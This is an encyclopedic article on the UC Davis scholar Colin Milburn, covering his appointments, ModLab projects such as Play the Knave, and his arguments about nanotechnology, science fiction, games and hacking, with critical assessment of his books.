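# Colin Milburn, scholar of literature, science and technology at UC Davis

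## Who is Colin Milburn, and what posts has he held?

Colin Milburn is a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies how literature, science and technology shape one another. The interests UC Davis lists for him include gothic horror, science fiction, video games, nanotechnology, the history of physics and biology, and the digital humanities, which is the use of computing in fields such as literature and history. His three main books are *Nanovision* (2008), on nanotechnology and the fiction around it, and *Mondo Nano* (2015) and *Respawn* (2018), on games, gamers and hackers. He directs two research groups on the Davis campus, an experimental media laboratory called ModLab and the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Experimental Futures (CAIEF).

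### Some terms

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make science and technology and how both affect society. STS scholars look at "knowledge production, scientific practices, and therapeutics in social and cultural context", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Science Studies*. Given a result in physics, they are more likely to ask how it came to count as knowledge, who paid for it and what people then did with it than whether it is right. Even so, the undergraduate major at Davis includes advanced training in at least one natural or engineering science, according to UC Davis' *Science & Technology Studies Major Requirements*.

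Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler put forward a more ambitious version, in which tiny machines would build objects atom by atom. Such predictions often appear alongside talk of the singularity, a predicted point at which technology changes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows.

In Milburn's field, posthumanism refers to thought about what follows once scholars stop treating "the human" as fixed or central. It differs from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as aging and death. Milburn was using the vocabulary of posthumanism early on. In 2007, before his book *Nanovision* came out, the UC New Media Research Directory's entry *Milburn, Colin* included a passage from it that describes humanism breaking down through "increasing collisions between flesh and technology".

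### Education and appointments

Milburn earned a BA in 1998 and a BS and an MA in 1999, all at Stanford, and finished his doctoral work at Harvard in 2005. UC Davis lists the Harvard degree as "Ph.D./Ph.D.", which presumably means two doctorates, but does not give the fields. In *New endowed chair blends science and humanities*, UC Davis described him as educated in molecular biology, the history of science, and literature. The Stanford BS was most likely in biology and the Harvard doctorates in the other two subjects, though the university does not say which subject goes with which degree.

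His early articles have the same mixture. The journal *Configurations* published his essay on nanotechnology and science fiction in 2002, three years before he left Harvard, and two anthologies had reprinted it by 2007. He also published articles on Darwin and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida (2003), syphilis in the work of the Elizabethan poet Edmund Spenser (2004), and Jack the Ripper and Victorian vivisection (2007).

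Milburn joined UC Davis in 2005, mainly because it gave him room to combine science, history and literature, according to the university. Two years later he was an assistant professor of English and a member of the science and technology studies (STS) program. According to the UC New Media Research Directory, he was then finishing a project on nanoscience and video games and working on a book about monsters and abnormal organisms in biology, with the working title *Monstrology*. UC Davis does not include it among the titles it now lists for him. By 2012 he was an associate professor of English, and he later became a full professor in English, STS, and Cinema and Digital Media.

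His three appointments overlap in his teaching. His undergraduate course "Video Games and Culture" is listed in all three departments. "Writing Science", on the role of texts and writing in making scientific knowledge, and his course on the history of science fiction from the nineteenth century onward are listed in both STS and English. He has also taught doctoral seminars such as "Inventing the Posthuman" and "Cyberpunk and Cyberculture".

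In 2012 the university made him the first holder of the Gary Snyder Chair in Science and the Humanities, a post he still has. The chair is endowed, which means the university invests a donation and uses the fund to support each holder's research. The $1 million gift came from the estate of Charlie Soderquist, who died in 2004. He was a high-tech entrepreneur who had studied at Davis and served as a regent of the University of California (a member of its governing board). Soderquist was a friend and admirer of Gary Snyder, the Pulitzer Prize-winning poet, essayist and environmental activist, who was by then an emeritus professor of English at Davis.

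The chair is meant to bring the sciences and the humanities together in one person's research and teaching. UC Davis said that only a handful of endowed professorships in the country had that as their main focus. For Milburn, Snyder's view that nature and culture are entangled was a foundation for such work. He also liked that the chair marked a friendship, saying that in his experience "the best interdisciplinary work begins in friendship."

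Milburn also led STS at Davis for some years, first as a program and then as a department, but sources conflict on when his term as chair ended. He was director of the program by the spring of 2020, according to UC Davis' *Colin Milburn*, a page on the site of a lecture series that was then adjusting to the coronavirus shelter-in-place order. By 2024 STS was a department, and UC Davis called him its chair when it announced the AI center. UC Davis' catalog entry *Science & Technology Studies* lists his term as ending on June 30, 2026. But a year before that date, the historian of computing Jeffrey Yost (2025), in *New Book from CBI Research Fellow Prof. Gerardo Con Díaz*, told a mailing list of colleagues that Con Díaz had just become chair. Perhaps Milburn stepped down early and the catalog kept the original end date, but that is a guess.

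Con Díaz now chairs STS, as a UC Davis list of administrators revised on September 30 shows (UC Davis, 2026). Milburn's profile on the department's website still lists him as "Department Chair", but this is out of date.

An older version of Milburn's English department profile at UC Davis lists him as "Professor" and chair of STS. The newest version, *Colin Milburn*, no longer lists him as chair of STS. It lists him as Distinguished Professor, Gary Snyder Chair in Science and the Humanities, director of ModLab and director of CAIEF. He remains a professor in all three departments and is affiliated with the programs in Cultural Studies, Performance Studies and Critical Theory.

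### ModLab

Milburn is the founding director of ModLab, which he has led since 2008. It was first called the Humanities Innovation Lab, and the newer name presumably comes from "modding", the gamers' practice of altering a commercial game to make something else. The lab says in *Welcome to ModLab* that it concentrates on new media and "processes of modification". Its research programs include the cultural study of games and code, hacking, links between play and surveillance, and the use of games as a form of scholarship. Student interns, many of them humanities majors, do much of the work. Milburn told UC Davis for its article *ModLab* that they can write software, do historical research and data analysis, or work on design, and that the "magic recipe" is to put all of them on the same problem.

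One of the lab's early pieces, "Going to the Movies in Paris in the 1930s" (2011), shows what Milburn meant at the time by "playable scholarship". It drew on research by Eric Smoodin, a professor of American studies at Davis who studies film audiences. The team built the cinemas of Paris as a virtual space instead of describing them on the page. Visitors could walk through it roughly as a moviegoer of the period would have. One version ran in Second Life, a commercial online world whose users build their own 3D settings. The other ran in KeckCAVES, a campus facility that earth scientists and others used to move around inside large data sets.

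The lab chose Second Life because it wanted "off-the-shelf" methods that scholars elsewhere could copy without writing their own engine. Smoodin and Milburn developed the project with Joseph Dumit, Caren Kaplan, Ingrid Lagos, Josef Nguyen and Oliver Kreylos. UC Davis called it a prototype, which seems accurate. It showed that a film historian's findings could take this form, but the university reported no new finding about Parisian audiences from walking through it.

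The next venture, the Interactive and Multi-Modal Experience Research Syndicate (IMMERSe), was much larger. It joined the Davis lab to the Games Institute at the University of Waterloo in Canada and several other universities. The partners planned to study the cultural impact of video games and immersive technologies. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada provided $2.5 million for the whole partnership, and Milburn was to be a co-principal investigator for six years. These details come from the 2012 announcement, which is evidence of the partners' plans and the lab's standing at the time, but doesn't establish what the project produced.

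Play the Knave, begun in 2013, is the lab's best-documented product. Players choose a scene from Shakespeare, a stage and a set of on-screen actors, then perform the scene themselves, according to *All the world's a stage* in the student newspaper The California Aggie. A Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing camera, tracks their bodies. The lab's own software, Mekanimator, processes the camera data and makes it available to other programs, which can map the players' movements and voices onto three-dimensional figures. UC Davis ModLab's *Projects* includes "theatrical karaoke", a fair description of the game, among its suggested uses for Mekanimator.

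The lab designed the game for theater lobbies and similar installations, schools, and entertainment, and launched it to the public on February 2, 2020. Its developers believe that staging a scene, even through a cartoon body, builds the skills people need to enjoy a play as spectators. They have tried it in schools, where UC Davis reported that a dozen English majors played it with elementary, middle and high school students to see how it might improve their reading and writing. The students had fun, according to the report, but it does not establish whether they read any better afterward.

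Milburn and three colleagues, Gina Bloom, Evan Buswell and Nick Toothman, later wrote a book about making the game, *Experimenting with Shakespeare: Games and Play in the Laboratory* (2024). It is partly a history of ModLab, where computer scientists and media designers worked with literary scholars, performance theorists and historians of science. According to UC Davis's summary in *NEW BOOK*, it argues that play can create knowledge as well as present it, and that improvisational Shakespearean theater can serve as a model for how a laboratory works. The book's main example is Play the Knave itself, which came out of the lab's improvised methods. Milburn and his colleagues can describe that process in more detail than any outsider could, but they are also judging their own experiment, and one game from one lab is limited evidence for a claim about collaborative work in the sciences as well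 as the arts.

Much of the lab's other work is political. In Frack the Game (2016), players run gas companies that compete to extract as much as they can before the world ends. In Buypartisan (2017), they manage political parties in an election that unregulated money gradually corrupts. For Destination Wedding 2070 (2019), participants improvised a story online, set in a world based on climate projections from a high-emissions scenario. The lab has also made live-action role-playing games, a performance that turns economic data into music, and, in 2022, a science fiction storyline for Foldit, a game whose players help with protein research.

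Only some of this work can be credited to Milburn personally. Where the UC Davis ModLab names a project's developers, it lists him for the Paris cinemas and for Sivad (2019–2020), a live-action game whose fictional world plays with ideas from physics and chemistry. For other pieces, Milburn ran the place where they happened, but the work was mainly by other people, such as the performance artist Larry Bogad or John Zibell, who staged a mixed-reality project on Samuel Beckett with Kreylos in 2014.

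### Collaborators and honors

The lab seems to have led Milburn to write more often with other people. He is the sole author of all thirteen items from 2002 to 2019 on the English department's selected list of his articles and chapters. He wrote six of the nine from 2020 to 2024 with co-authors. The list is incomplete, but the shift is too sharp for selection to explain.

Milburn's largest group of co-authors, from the work on citizen science games, includes Melissa Wills, Katherine Buse, Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal, Josh Aaron Miller, Seth Cooper and Justin Siegel. He wrote on superhero comics with Mark Jerng (2020) and on the social side of quantum technologies with Christopher Coenen, Alexei Grinbaum, Armin Grunwald and Pieter Vermaas (2022). With Rita Raley, he wrote a 2020 chapter in a handbook on media and risk and the later essay about generative AI. He has also edited books with others,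 including *Practices of Speculation* (2020) with Jeanne Cortiel, Christine Hantke and Jan Hutta.

The first honor UC Davis lists for Milburn is a Hellman Foundation Fellowship in 2008–2009. He then received a UC Davis Chancellor's Fellowship, which the university dates to 2010–2015 in one place and 2011–2016 in another, and a UC President's Faculty Research Fellowship in the Humanities for 2012–2013. In 2015, the International Association for the Fantastic in the Arts gave him its Distinguished Scholar Award, *Mondo Nano* won the Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize, and he began a New Directions Fellowship from the Mellon Foundation that ran until 2017. The Distinguished Scholar Award and the book prize are the clearest signs of his reputation outside California, and both come from the study of science fiction and the fantastic. The list includes no honors from learned societies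 in the history of science or in STS, the field whose department he later chaired.

Milburn's later awards came from UC Davis. In 2017 the Academic Senate gave him its Distinguished Teaching Award for graduate and professional education. In 2020 he was the first recipient of the Dean's Prize for Distinguished Contributions to the Liberal Arts and Sciences, a privately funded award of $10,000 open to all tenured faculty in the College of Letters and Science. In *Colin Milburn First Recipient of Dean's Award for Liberal Arts and Sciences*, Jeffrey Day quoted the faculty committee as saying that Milburn embodied the idea behind the prize more than any other candidate. The interim dean, Ari Kelman, praised his research and, at equal length, his kindness as a colleague.

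## What did he argue about nanotechnology, the singularity and transhumanism?

Milburn argues in his early work that nobody, including the scientists who most want to, can cleanly separate nanotechnology from science fiction. He first made this argument in his 2002 *Configurations* essay, "Nanotechnology in the Age of Posthuman Engineering: Science Fiction as Science", and reworked the essay as the first chapter of *Nanovision* (2008). In 2019 he returned to the problem through the career of the physicist Gerald Feinberg, whose hopes for humanity included indefinite life and perhaps a shared mind.

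### The quarrel over science fiction

In the 2002 essay, Milburn noted that articles on nanotechnology, including reports of experiments in scientific journals, tended to jump from a modest result to an enormous promise, such as materials that heal themselves or machines the size of a virus. He called this kind of text "nanowriting". It presented each experiment as a step towards a future that was "already inevitable", a phrase that Vector's *Reading List* quotes in a hostile review for the British Science Fiction Association. As early as 1959, in the lecture that many people regard as the founding statement of the field, the physicist Richard Feynman called moving atoms one by one "a development which I think cannot be avoided", according to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*.

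Drexler drew most of the criticism. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he predicted that tiny machines he called molecular assemblers would make "virtually anything from common materials without labor", cure disease and copy themselves. In 1996 Gary Stix of *Scientific American* compared his writings to the romances of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides complained of nanomachines that belonged in *Star Trek*, and the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block wanted the field to get away from "the giggle factor". *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike* (Raulerson, 2011), a long review of *Nanovision*, collects these remarks from Milburn's first chapter.

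The field's defenders responded by trying to exclude science fiction, often while borrowing from it. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, told readers to "set pulp fiction aside" because the real thing was more amazing. Milburn called Drexler's book "a veritable checklist of science fiction clichés". Some on Drexler's side openly acknowledged the influence. In the foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky credited science fiction writers with the most successful predictions of the future. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, once ran a news item headed "Nanotechnologists inspired by … science fiction" that began "Our secret is out".

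Milburn's reply to both camps was that influence runs both ways. His best-documented example is the idea, in Feynman's lecture, of robot hands that make smaller hands, which make still smaller ones. Robert Heinlein had described such a device in his 1942 novella "Waldo", whose hero uses it for surgery inside cells. The physicist Richard Jones noted in *Feynman, Waldo and the Wickedest Man in the World*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that there is no evidence Feynman read the story. But Feynman's friend Al Hibbs, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, certainly had. Hibbs wrote a patent application for Heinlein's robot hands in February 1958 and discussed the idea with Feynman the following winter, suggesting a miniature robot surgeon.

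Milburn also speculated about a link from Heinlein back to the rocket engineer and occultist Jack Parsons, but Jones doubted that it meant anything. The Hibbs link is much firmer, and it shows where one idea in a famous lecture came from. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, a chapter in a volume Milburn co-edited, cites historical work by Chris Toumey, who found that the lecture had little immediate impact and gained its reputation as a founding event later. Nanotechnology's influence on science fiction is easier to show. Drexler's book made nanotechnology a popular plot device, as in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*.

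Later in the essay, Milburn made the stronger claim that nanowriting "falls into the domain of science fiction". He defined science fiction as writing that departs from current scientific thought in a way that transforms the world, and nanowriting fits this definition because it imagines nanomachines completely changing the world. He concluded that only a joined term such as "science (fiction)" adequately describes the field.

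The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if all science fiction has this feature, other kinds of writing can have it too, such as a religious prophecy or an overoptimistic grant proposal. Vector's reviewer made a related objection, that Milburn never analyzed a piece of fiction beside a piece of nanowriting to show that they were the same. The reviewer also said that he blurred the difference between how people present nanotechnology and how they practice it. This seems right, because Milburn quoted journal articles for their promises and gave much less attention to their results. These objections don't undermine the claim about two-way influence, which doesn't require science fiction and nanowriting to be identical.

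The reviewer also caught what looks like a misreading, which is awkward in an essay that depends on close reading. Milburn wrote that Stix called nanowriting a "subgenre of science fiction". Stix had just mentioned the fiction that Drexler inspired, and he used the phrase for "books about Drexlerian nanotechnology" that might interest teenagers in science as *Star Trek* does. He most likely meant novels, though his wording could also cover Drexler's own books. The reviewer concedes that Stix did think the rhetoric obscured the real science, so Milburn described his general position correctly.

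Near the end of the essay, Milburn declares that "we have already become posthuman", before anyone has built a working nanomachine. The reviewer treated this as absurd. As Milburn's field uses "posthuman", the claim means that once people can imagine rebuilding a body atom by atom, they stop thinking of "the human" as fixed. This is a reasonable claim about Drexler's readers, but it may not apply to everyone, since the evidence is what enthusiasts and novelists wrote, not what most people believed.

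### A future that nobody can picture

Milburn uses "nanovision" to mean a way of seeing that treats a nanotechnological future as already on its way and works from it. The tension in this view is clearest in the book's discussion of the singularity. Enthusiasts predict that nanotechnology will remake everything, including human beings, yet they also hold that nobody can see past the singularity, which the novelist Vernor Vinge described as an "opaque wall across the future". In a passage that Raulerson quotes, Milburn argues that both beliefs come from nanotechnology's supposed potential, which makes its future look "already inevitable" and also "uncertain and indeterminate".

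In Milburn's account, being unable to see past the wall encourages people to plan. If only a changed kind of person could see past it, then the way to find out what lies there is to build the tools that would change people. Researchers and funders act now on the future they expect, and their work makes that future look more likely. Milburn attributed the field's financial success at the time less to its "real accomplishments" than to "its dream of the future". This is a plausible account of how funding works, though a quotation from an enthusiast doesn't show why a particular agency paid.

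Milburn's worked example is the scanning tunneling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented in 1981. It holds a very sharp metal tip just above a surface, and a small voltage drives electrons across the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the instrument can trace the height of the surface atom by atom as the tip scans across it. The operator can also push atoms around with the tip, as Don Eigler did in 1989 when he spelled "IBM" in individual atoms. Binnig and Rohrer (1999), in *In touch with atoms*, described such probes as instruments for imaging and measuring that "can serve at the same time as tools".

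For Milburn, this closes the gap between observing a world and making one. He argues that a person with nanovision helps to produce the future they see, much as the microscopist helps to make what they observe. This is partly right about the microscope, but an operator can image a surface without rearranging it. Jones adds that other techniques had already reached effectively atomic resolution, and that most applications of nanotechnology control atoms by quite different methods. The comparison with the future is weaker still, because the microscope moves atoms that are already under its tip, whereas molecular assemblers don't exist yet. The forecast may make people work harder to build them, but they could still fail because of the chemistry.

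The book's third chapter discusses gray goo, the imagined disaster in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world. Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) is perhaps its most famous version in fiction, and Scientific American's *Shamans of Small* treats runaway nanobots as an update of the Frankenstein story. Milburn was interested in why gray goo embarrassed the field. Promoters promised complete control over matter, and gray goo was the same technology out of control. By dismissing it as fiction, they could present nanotechnology as safe and even protective. His last chapter follows human bodies as nanomachines take them apart in novels and horror stories. It proposes "love" instead of resistance, by which he means openness to what is different from oneself. This is the closest the book comes to recommending a posthuman future, but it recommends only an attitude and gives little help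 with drafting safety rules.

Reviewers disagreed about *Nanovision*. A laboratory scientist writing for Times Higher Education found most of it obscure, objected that it set Nobel laureates beside journalists without testing what either said, and planned to show it to graduate students as "a truly dreadful survey of the subject". Toumey, in *Nature Nanotechnology*, called it the best account of the ideas and words that accompany the field. The publisher selected that praise for its own page, but it does describe what the book covers. Readers can learn a lot from the book about how nanotechnologists talked, but the Times Higher reviewer wanted to know what they could do.

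### Gerald Feinberg and the management of the future

Milburn (2019) made the fullest historical case for this argument in *Ahead of Time*. Feinberg, a particle physicist at Columbia University who had correctly predicted the muon neutrino, was a devoted reader of science fiction. According to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Feinberg said that James Blish's story "Beep" (1954) had started him thinking about faster-than-light particles.

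In the story, the Dirac communicator sends messages instantly to every other such device, with a short beep before each one. A video commentator, Dana Lje, discovers that the beep contains every message that anyone has sent or ever will send. A government agency, the Service, then listens to messages from the future and makes sure that the events they describe happen. Its officers believe events are fixed but don't dare find out what would happen if they stopped supervising, so they act as "Event Police". Lje does something similar when she learns that she will marry the head of the Service and sets out, successfully, to convince herself that she loves him.

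Feinberg's physics began from special relativity, in which a particle with mass m and speed v has energy mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. As v approaches c, the energy grows without limit, so nothing with ordinary mass can reach light speed. Three other physicists had proposed in 1962 that a particle that was always faster than light would never have to cross that barrier. For such a particle, the number under the square root is negative, so the energy is real only if the mass is an imaginary number. In 1967, Feinberg described such particles with quantum field theory and named them tachyons, from the Greek for "swift".

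Feinberg, developing an idea from the 1962 paper, argued that observers for whom a tachyon travels backward in time would describe it as an ordinary positive-energy particle going forward in time in the opposite direction. A detector picking up tachyons from the future would appear to emit them spontaneously. He concluded that nobody could use tachyons to send reliable signals, which rules out Blish's communicator.

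Milburn therefore looks for the story's influence elsewhere, arguing that both Feinberg and the Service worked "as if" something were real and let that assumption guide what they did next. Milburn calls this "a science fiction way of doing science". Feinberg named the tachyon "in anticipation of the possible discovery", and physicists went looking for it. By 1970 he conceded that the results suggested it might not exist, but he thought physicists would learn something from explaining why. Murray Gell-Mann had written about quarks in a similar spirit in 1964, when he was unsure whether they were real particles, and later experiments supported them. The method can therefore produce useful research whether or not the proposed particle exists, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether it does.

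The historical evidence is uneven. Benford reported the conversation in 1995, three years after Feinberg's death, and gave the communicator itself as the inspiration. Milburn infers the deeper literary debt from resemblances, and mostly presents it as an inference. Other exchanges between physics and fiction are much better documented. Feinberg sent an early manuscript to Arthur C. Clarke, who used it to tease Isaac Asimov in a science fiction magazine for saying that faster-than-light travel was impossible. One physicist cited time-travel stories by Heinlein and others in a 1971 paper on tachyon paradoxes. The first novel to use tachyons as a plot device was Blish's 1970 *Star Trek* novel.

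In his most ambitious speculation, *The Prometheus Project* (1968), Feinberg proposed that humanity choose its long-range goals through a worldwide democratic process. He argued that new technologies were forcing "world-shaking decisions" whose effects nobody could reverse, citing nuclear technology and the climate effects of industrial pollution as examples. He regretted that so few people took science fiction seriously as a source of goals and of warnings about where they might lead.

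Milburn argues that this deliberation pushes people towards re-engineering humanity before they have decided whether to do it. Planning centuries ahead requires people who can think that far, but humans die early and, in Feinberg's view, have a built-in "temporal provincialism". To plan well, they would have to overcome death and then their other limits. The first step would also be hard to undo, because people who had changed themselves would be unlikely to want their old attributes back. Feinberg suggested starting soon to think about what kind of society would suit new forms of consciousness, such as a single mind shared by all humans. On Milburn's reading, preparing for such a goal already commits people to it, and those who run the project become real-life Event Police.

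This is the most original part of the essay, but Milburn makes Feinberg sound more certain than he was. Feinberg wrote "If this road is chosen", and said that the attitude behind it, that people have a choice about what they are to be, was "perhaps" a logical extension of setting goals for humanity. In Milburn's paraphrase, changing humanity is itself the logical extension. Feinberg did lean that way, and wrote that some "reconstruction of man appears called for". But a person can debate a change for years and then refuse it. Deliberation becomes commitment only when something else happens, such as institutions beginning to spend money and reorganize around one answer.

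Feinberg also defended cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later science will revive them, in *Physics Today* in 1966. In the late 1980s he joined the board of advisors of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and develop policies for it. He thought the policy work was already behind: "We've already lost more time than we can afford." Most people would now call these views transhumanist, but Milburn calls them posthumanist, following the literary critic Ihab Hassan, who in the 1970s cited the Prometheus Project as a sign that five centuries of humanism might be ending.

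Milburn seems to endorse speculation as a method but only to describe the plan to remake humanity. In his closing paragraph, he writes that Feinberg's method "was never about predicting the future" but about preparing the conditions for a future "unrestrained by the present and its limits". He attributes this view to Feinberg and doesn't state it as his own, but his tone is warm and he never argues against Feinberg. He expresses his doubts as jokes, as when he says that the cryonics community must find it a tragedy that Feinberg didn't have himself frozen. Since the essay is about how a debate can settle its own outcome, Milburn should also have asked who would be able to say no to the plan.

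### What use is the fiction?

José López had raised that worry about nanotechnology fifteen years earlier, in *Bridging the Gaps* (2004). He built on Milburn's 2002 essay but made the narrower claim that writing about nanotechnology uses particular storytelling devices from science fiction, and that these do particular damage. The main one is the novum, a single invention from which everything else in an imagined world follows. In *Engines of Creation*, the novum is the assembler. López found the same structure in a report from a 2001 workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, where the novum is the merging of nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science. The report's editors imagined humanity becoming "like a single distributed and interconnected 'brain'", an idea close to Feinberg's shared mind that now appeared in a mainstream scientific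 document.

A novel has to make its invented history feel inevitable. López argues that when a policy report does the same with its forecast, it leaves little room for ethics, because nobody deliberates about what is going to happen anyway. Solutions that don't involve the technology are overlooked, and officials ask social scientists to help overcome public resistance rather than to question the forecast. Vector's reviewer told readers to skip Milburn and read López, and on this point the preference is fair, because López can say what is wrong with a given report without having to claim that it is science fiction.

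Raulerson was much friendlier to *Nanovision*, which he found persuasive and often exhilarating. One of his two complaints was that the opening chapter on science fiction has hardly any science fiction in it. The chapter briefly summarizes the plots of novels, and sustained readings, including one of Blish's "Surface Tension", come later. The Feinberg essay largely addresses this complaint, with pages on "Beep", Blish's *Star Trek* novel and Clarke's *Childhood's End*.

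The second, more fundamental complaint is that fiction in Milburn's work becomes a method for engineers and loses its distance from what they are doing. If a list of frequently asked questions from the Foresight Institute works as science fiction, Raulerson asked, "what is the point of a Neal Stephenson novel?" He suspected that fiction's only demonstrable function in Milburn's account was to create markets, including one for a product called "nano energy underclothes". The complaint also applies to the 2019 essay, which reads its stories closely, but mainly for what they gave to a physicist and his plans. By contrast, according to Vector's summary, López distinguished novelists, who use their futures as a starting point for criticism, from nanotechnology's promoters, who stop at the future itself.

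### Whether the machines would work

None of this settles whether anyone can build Drexler's assemblers. Smalley thought the obstacles were insurmountable and debated Drexler in print. The science columnists of the magazine F&SF judged that Smalley won the argument. Jones wrote in 2011 that the validity of Drexler's technical work had largely not been examined in detail. According to Urbanomic's *Synthesising Complexity*, neither Drexler's nanobots nor Feynman's little hands ever appeared, and public attention moved to other fields, including artificial intelligence.

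Milburn's argument doesn't address whether assemblers are possible, and López explicitly sets the question aside. This is legitimate in a study of rhetoric, since people can organize their work around a machine that will never run. But as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, when someone says that everything will change, one might first want to know how likely that is. The answer also affects how to interpret Milburn's evidence. If assemblers are possible, Feinberg had good reason to hurry. If they are impossible, the dream Milburn describes was mostly a way to raise money, and Raulerson's joke about underclothes is close to the truth.

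## What do his books on games and hacking argue?

In his books on games, Milburn extends his argument about fiction and research to people who play. He argues that people who play with a technology, whether they are chemists, gamers or hackers, come to see it as something they can change. He made an early version of this argument in "Modifiable Futures: Science Fiction at the Bench", a 2010 article in the history of science journal *Isis*. There he argued that scientists treat science fiction much as modders treat a game, keeping most of it and altering the parts they want to change.

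Milburn (2018) gives a good example in *Respawn*, the computer scientists John Shoch and Jon Hupp. Their research on self-copying "worm" programs drew on the film *The Blob* and on John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a worm spreads through a computer network and exposes the government's secrets. Shoch and Hupp kept the idea of the worm but left out the rebellion, and used their programs to put idle computers to work. The comparison with modding improves on the claim that nanowriting is science fiction, because a historian can say how a mod differs from the original.

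The article also reached people outside the history of science. The design studio Near Future Laboratory discussed it in a blog post, *The Future is a Mod*, after the novelist Bruce Sterling pointed it out.

### Play in the nanotechnology laboratory

In the prize-winning *Mondo Nano* (2015), Milburn argues that play is part of how people do nanotechnology. He discusses the molecular car, a single molecule that chemists build in the shape of a car. They don't need the name to study how the molecule moves across a surface, but it makes a small result sound like the start of an industry. Milburn sees an impulse to play in this habit of turning "the most elementary acts of atomic manipulation into signs of revolution".

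Milburn uses two ideas of play in *Mondo Nano*, according to James Tobias, a professor of English at UC Riverside who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books. The first comes from the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga, who wrote in 1938 that play happens in a time and place set apart from ordinary life. This describes a laboratory about as well as a video game. The second comes at the end of the book, where Milburn turns to Derrida, who contrasted a nostalgic kind of play, which tends to close off interpretation, with a kind that keeps it open without limit. Huizinga's idea helps explain why people try things in a game or a laboratory that they would not try elsewhere, and Derrida's raises the question of whether their experiments give anyone else more freedom to act.

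Milburn studies stories and games about soldiers in "nanosuits" alongside scientists' plans for real ones. These high-tech suits would give the wearer superhuman abilities. He argues that both the fiction and the plans belong to a "military-entertainment complex" that drafts people into its systems. He calls this the "machinic draft" and defines it as a "technological capture of unwilling soldiers or civilians that transforms them into killing machines". He thinks people can also resist it through play.

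"Draft" is too strong a word for what happens to someone who buys a shooting game and can switch it off. *Respawn* offers better evidence for a weaker claim, that games can be a kind of military recruitment even if they don't turn players into killing machines. In December 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced Verigames, a set of puzzle games whose players helped to check software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some of the games had stories that hid this purpose. The project's website explained it openly, but a person who went straight to the puzzles could have done defense work without knowing it.

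Tobias admired the book's ambition and thought Milburn took play seriously. His main complaint was that Milburn often describes an effect before its cause, which may come in a later chapter with no clear link back. He also found the method unclear. The chapters have binary numbers and allusive titles, and Milburn keeps asking leading questions, such as "So then, smarty pants, can you take a joke?" Tobias suspected that readers go along with some claims because they are enjoying themselves.

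The more serious complaint is about causes. Milburn argues that the same historical forces produce both nanotechnology research and the themes of digital games. A resemblance between a soldier in a game and a soldier in a research proposal doesn't establish this, because the game's designers may have read about the research, or the researchers may have played the game. Milburn would need to identify the common cause and show that it shaped both.

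### Hackers and science fiction

*Respawn* has a wider subject, which Milburn calls "technogenic life". In his introduction he defines this as how the conditions for life "emerge, evolve, and transmogrify in the era of advanced technoscience", especially as computers spread into everything. He focuses on the new ways of living that people develop through digital media, particularly video games. His examples include hackers, pirates, trolls, feminist geeks and people who modify games. These cases are much clearer than the book's central term, which is defined so broadly that it is hard to say what it leaves out.

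The title of *Respawn* comes from gaming, where to respawn is to come back to life after dying, a usage that began with a 1994 version of the shooting game *Doom*. For Milburn, the word stands for trying again and for the energy a game builds up in its players. He says that most commercial games use up this energy through rewards and satisfying endings. He also concedes that players who overthrow tyrants in games mostly don't carry the revolt into politics, but his argument is about the exceptions.

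Milburn traces the link between games and hacking to *Spacewar!*, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in the early 1960s. He sums up the relationship between science fiction and hacking as "science fiction is the theory, hacking is the practice." One of the programmers, Steve Russell, had just read E. E. Smith's Lensman novels, whose heroes had to "invent their way out of their problem" while villains chased them across the galaxy. The programmers worked in a similar way. They plotted the real night sky and calculated the gravity of a central star, but the computer couldn't also handle gravity for the torpedoes, so they exempted the torpedoes and made up an excuse about "photon bombs".

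This is well supported for *Spacewar!*, since two of its creators said that the novels shaped the project. Much of the later evidence consists of names. The Shadow Brokers, who began leaking stolen National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tools in 2016, took their name from a character in the *Mass Effect* games. Another group, named after a monster in the film *Howard the Duck*, stole data from healthcare organizations and held it for ransom. Such names show what hackers watched and played, but the second group is unlikely to have got its ethics from the film.

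### Anonymous

Anonymous is a better test, because its members did turn to politics. It began among pranksters on 4chan, an online message board where people post without names. In 2008 the Church of Scientology tried to stop a Tom Cruise interview from spreading online. The pranksters responded with a campaign called Project Chanology and announced that they would destroy the church's organization "for the good of mankind, and for our own enjoyment". The campaign soon became a worldwide protest against the church's legal, economic and religious practices.

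Milburn treats the joke as part of the politics. Members of Anonymous called this malicious fun "the lulz", and he counts it among the practices of technogenic life. He also thinks science fiction helps explain why they targeted Scientology. Its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, wrote science fiction, and some members of Anonymous objected to the church using the genre to mislead people. Milburn quotes the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, who called Scientology "the perfect inversion of what geeks and hackers value" because it was closed and guarded its intellectual property.

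The connection with games is clearest in Operation NSA, which Anonymous launched in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance. Anonymous compared the voting records of US lawmakers with their campaign donations from defense contractors and private intelligence companies, and publicized the results through leaflets, coordinated Twitter posts and rallies. In its announcement of the operation, Anonymous warned that the NSA "will lose the game" and ended with "All your base will belong to us."

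The last line adapts a mistranslation from the 1992 European version of the Japanese game *Zero Wing*, in which a cyborg invader tells a spaceship captain that "All your base are belong to us." Gamers had repeated it for years as a joke about total domination before protesters changed it to "All your data are belong to U.S." The German artist Nils Knoblich put that version on posters in Kassel. According to Knoblich, a photograph of one received more than 500,000 views online within 48 hours.

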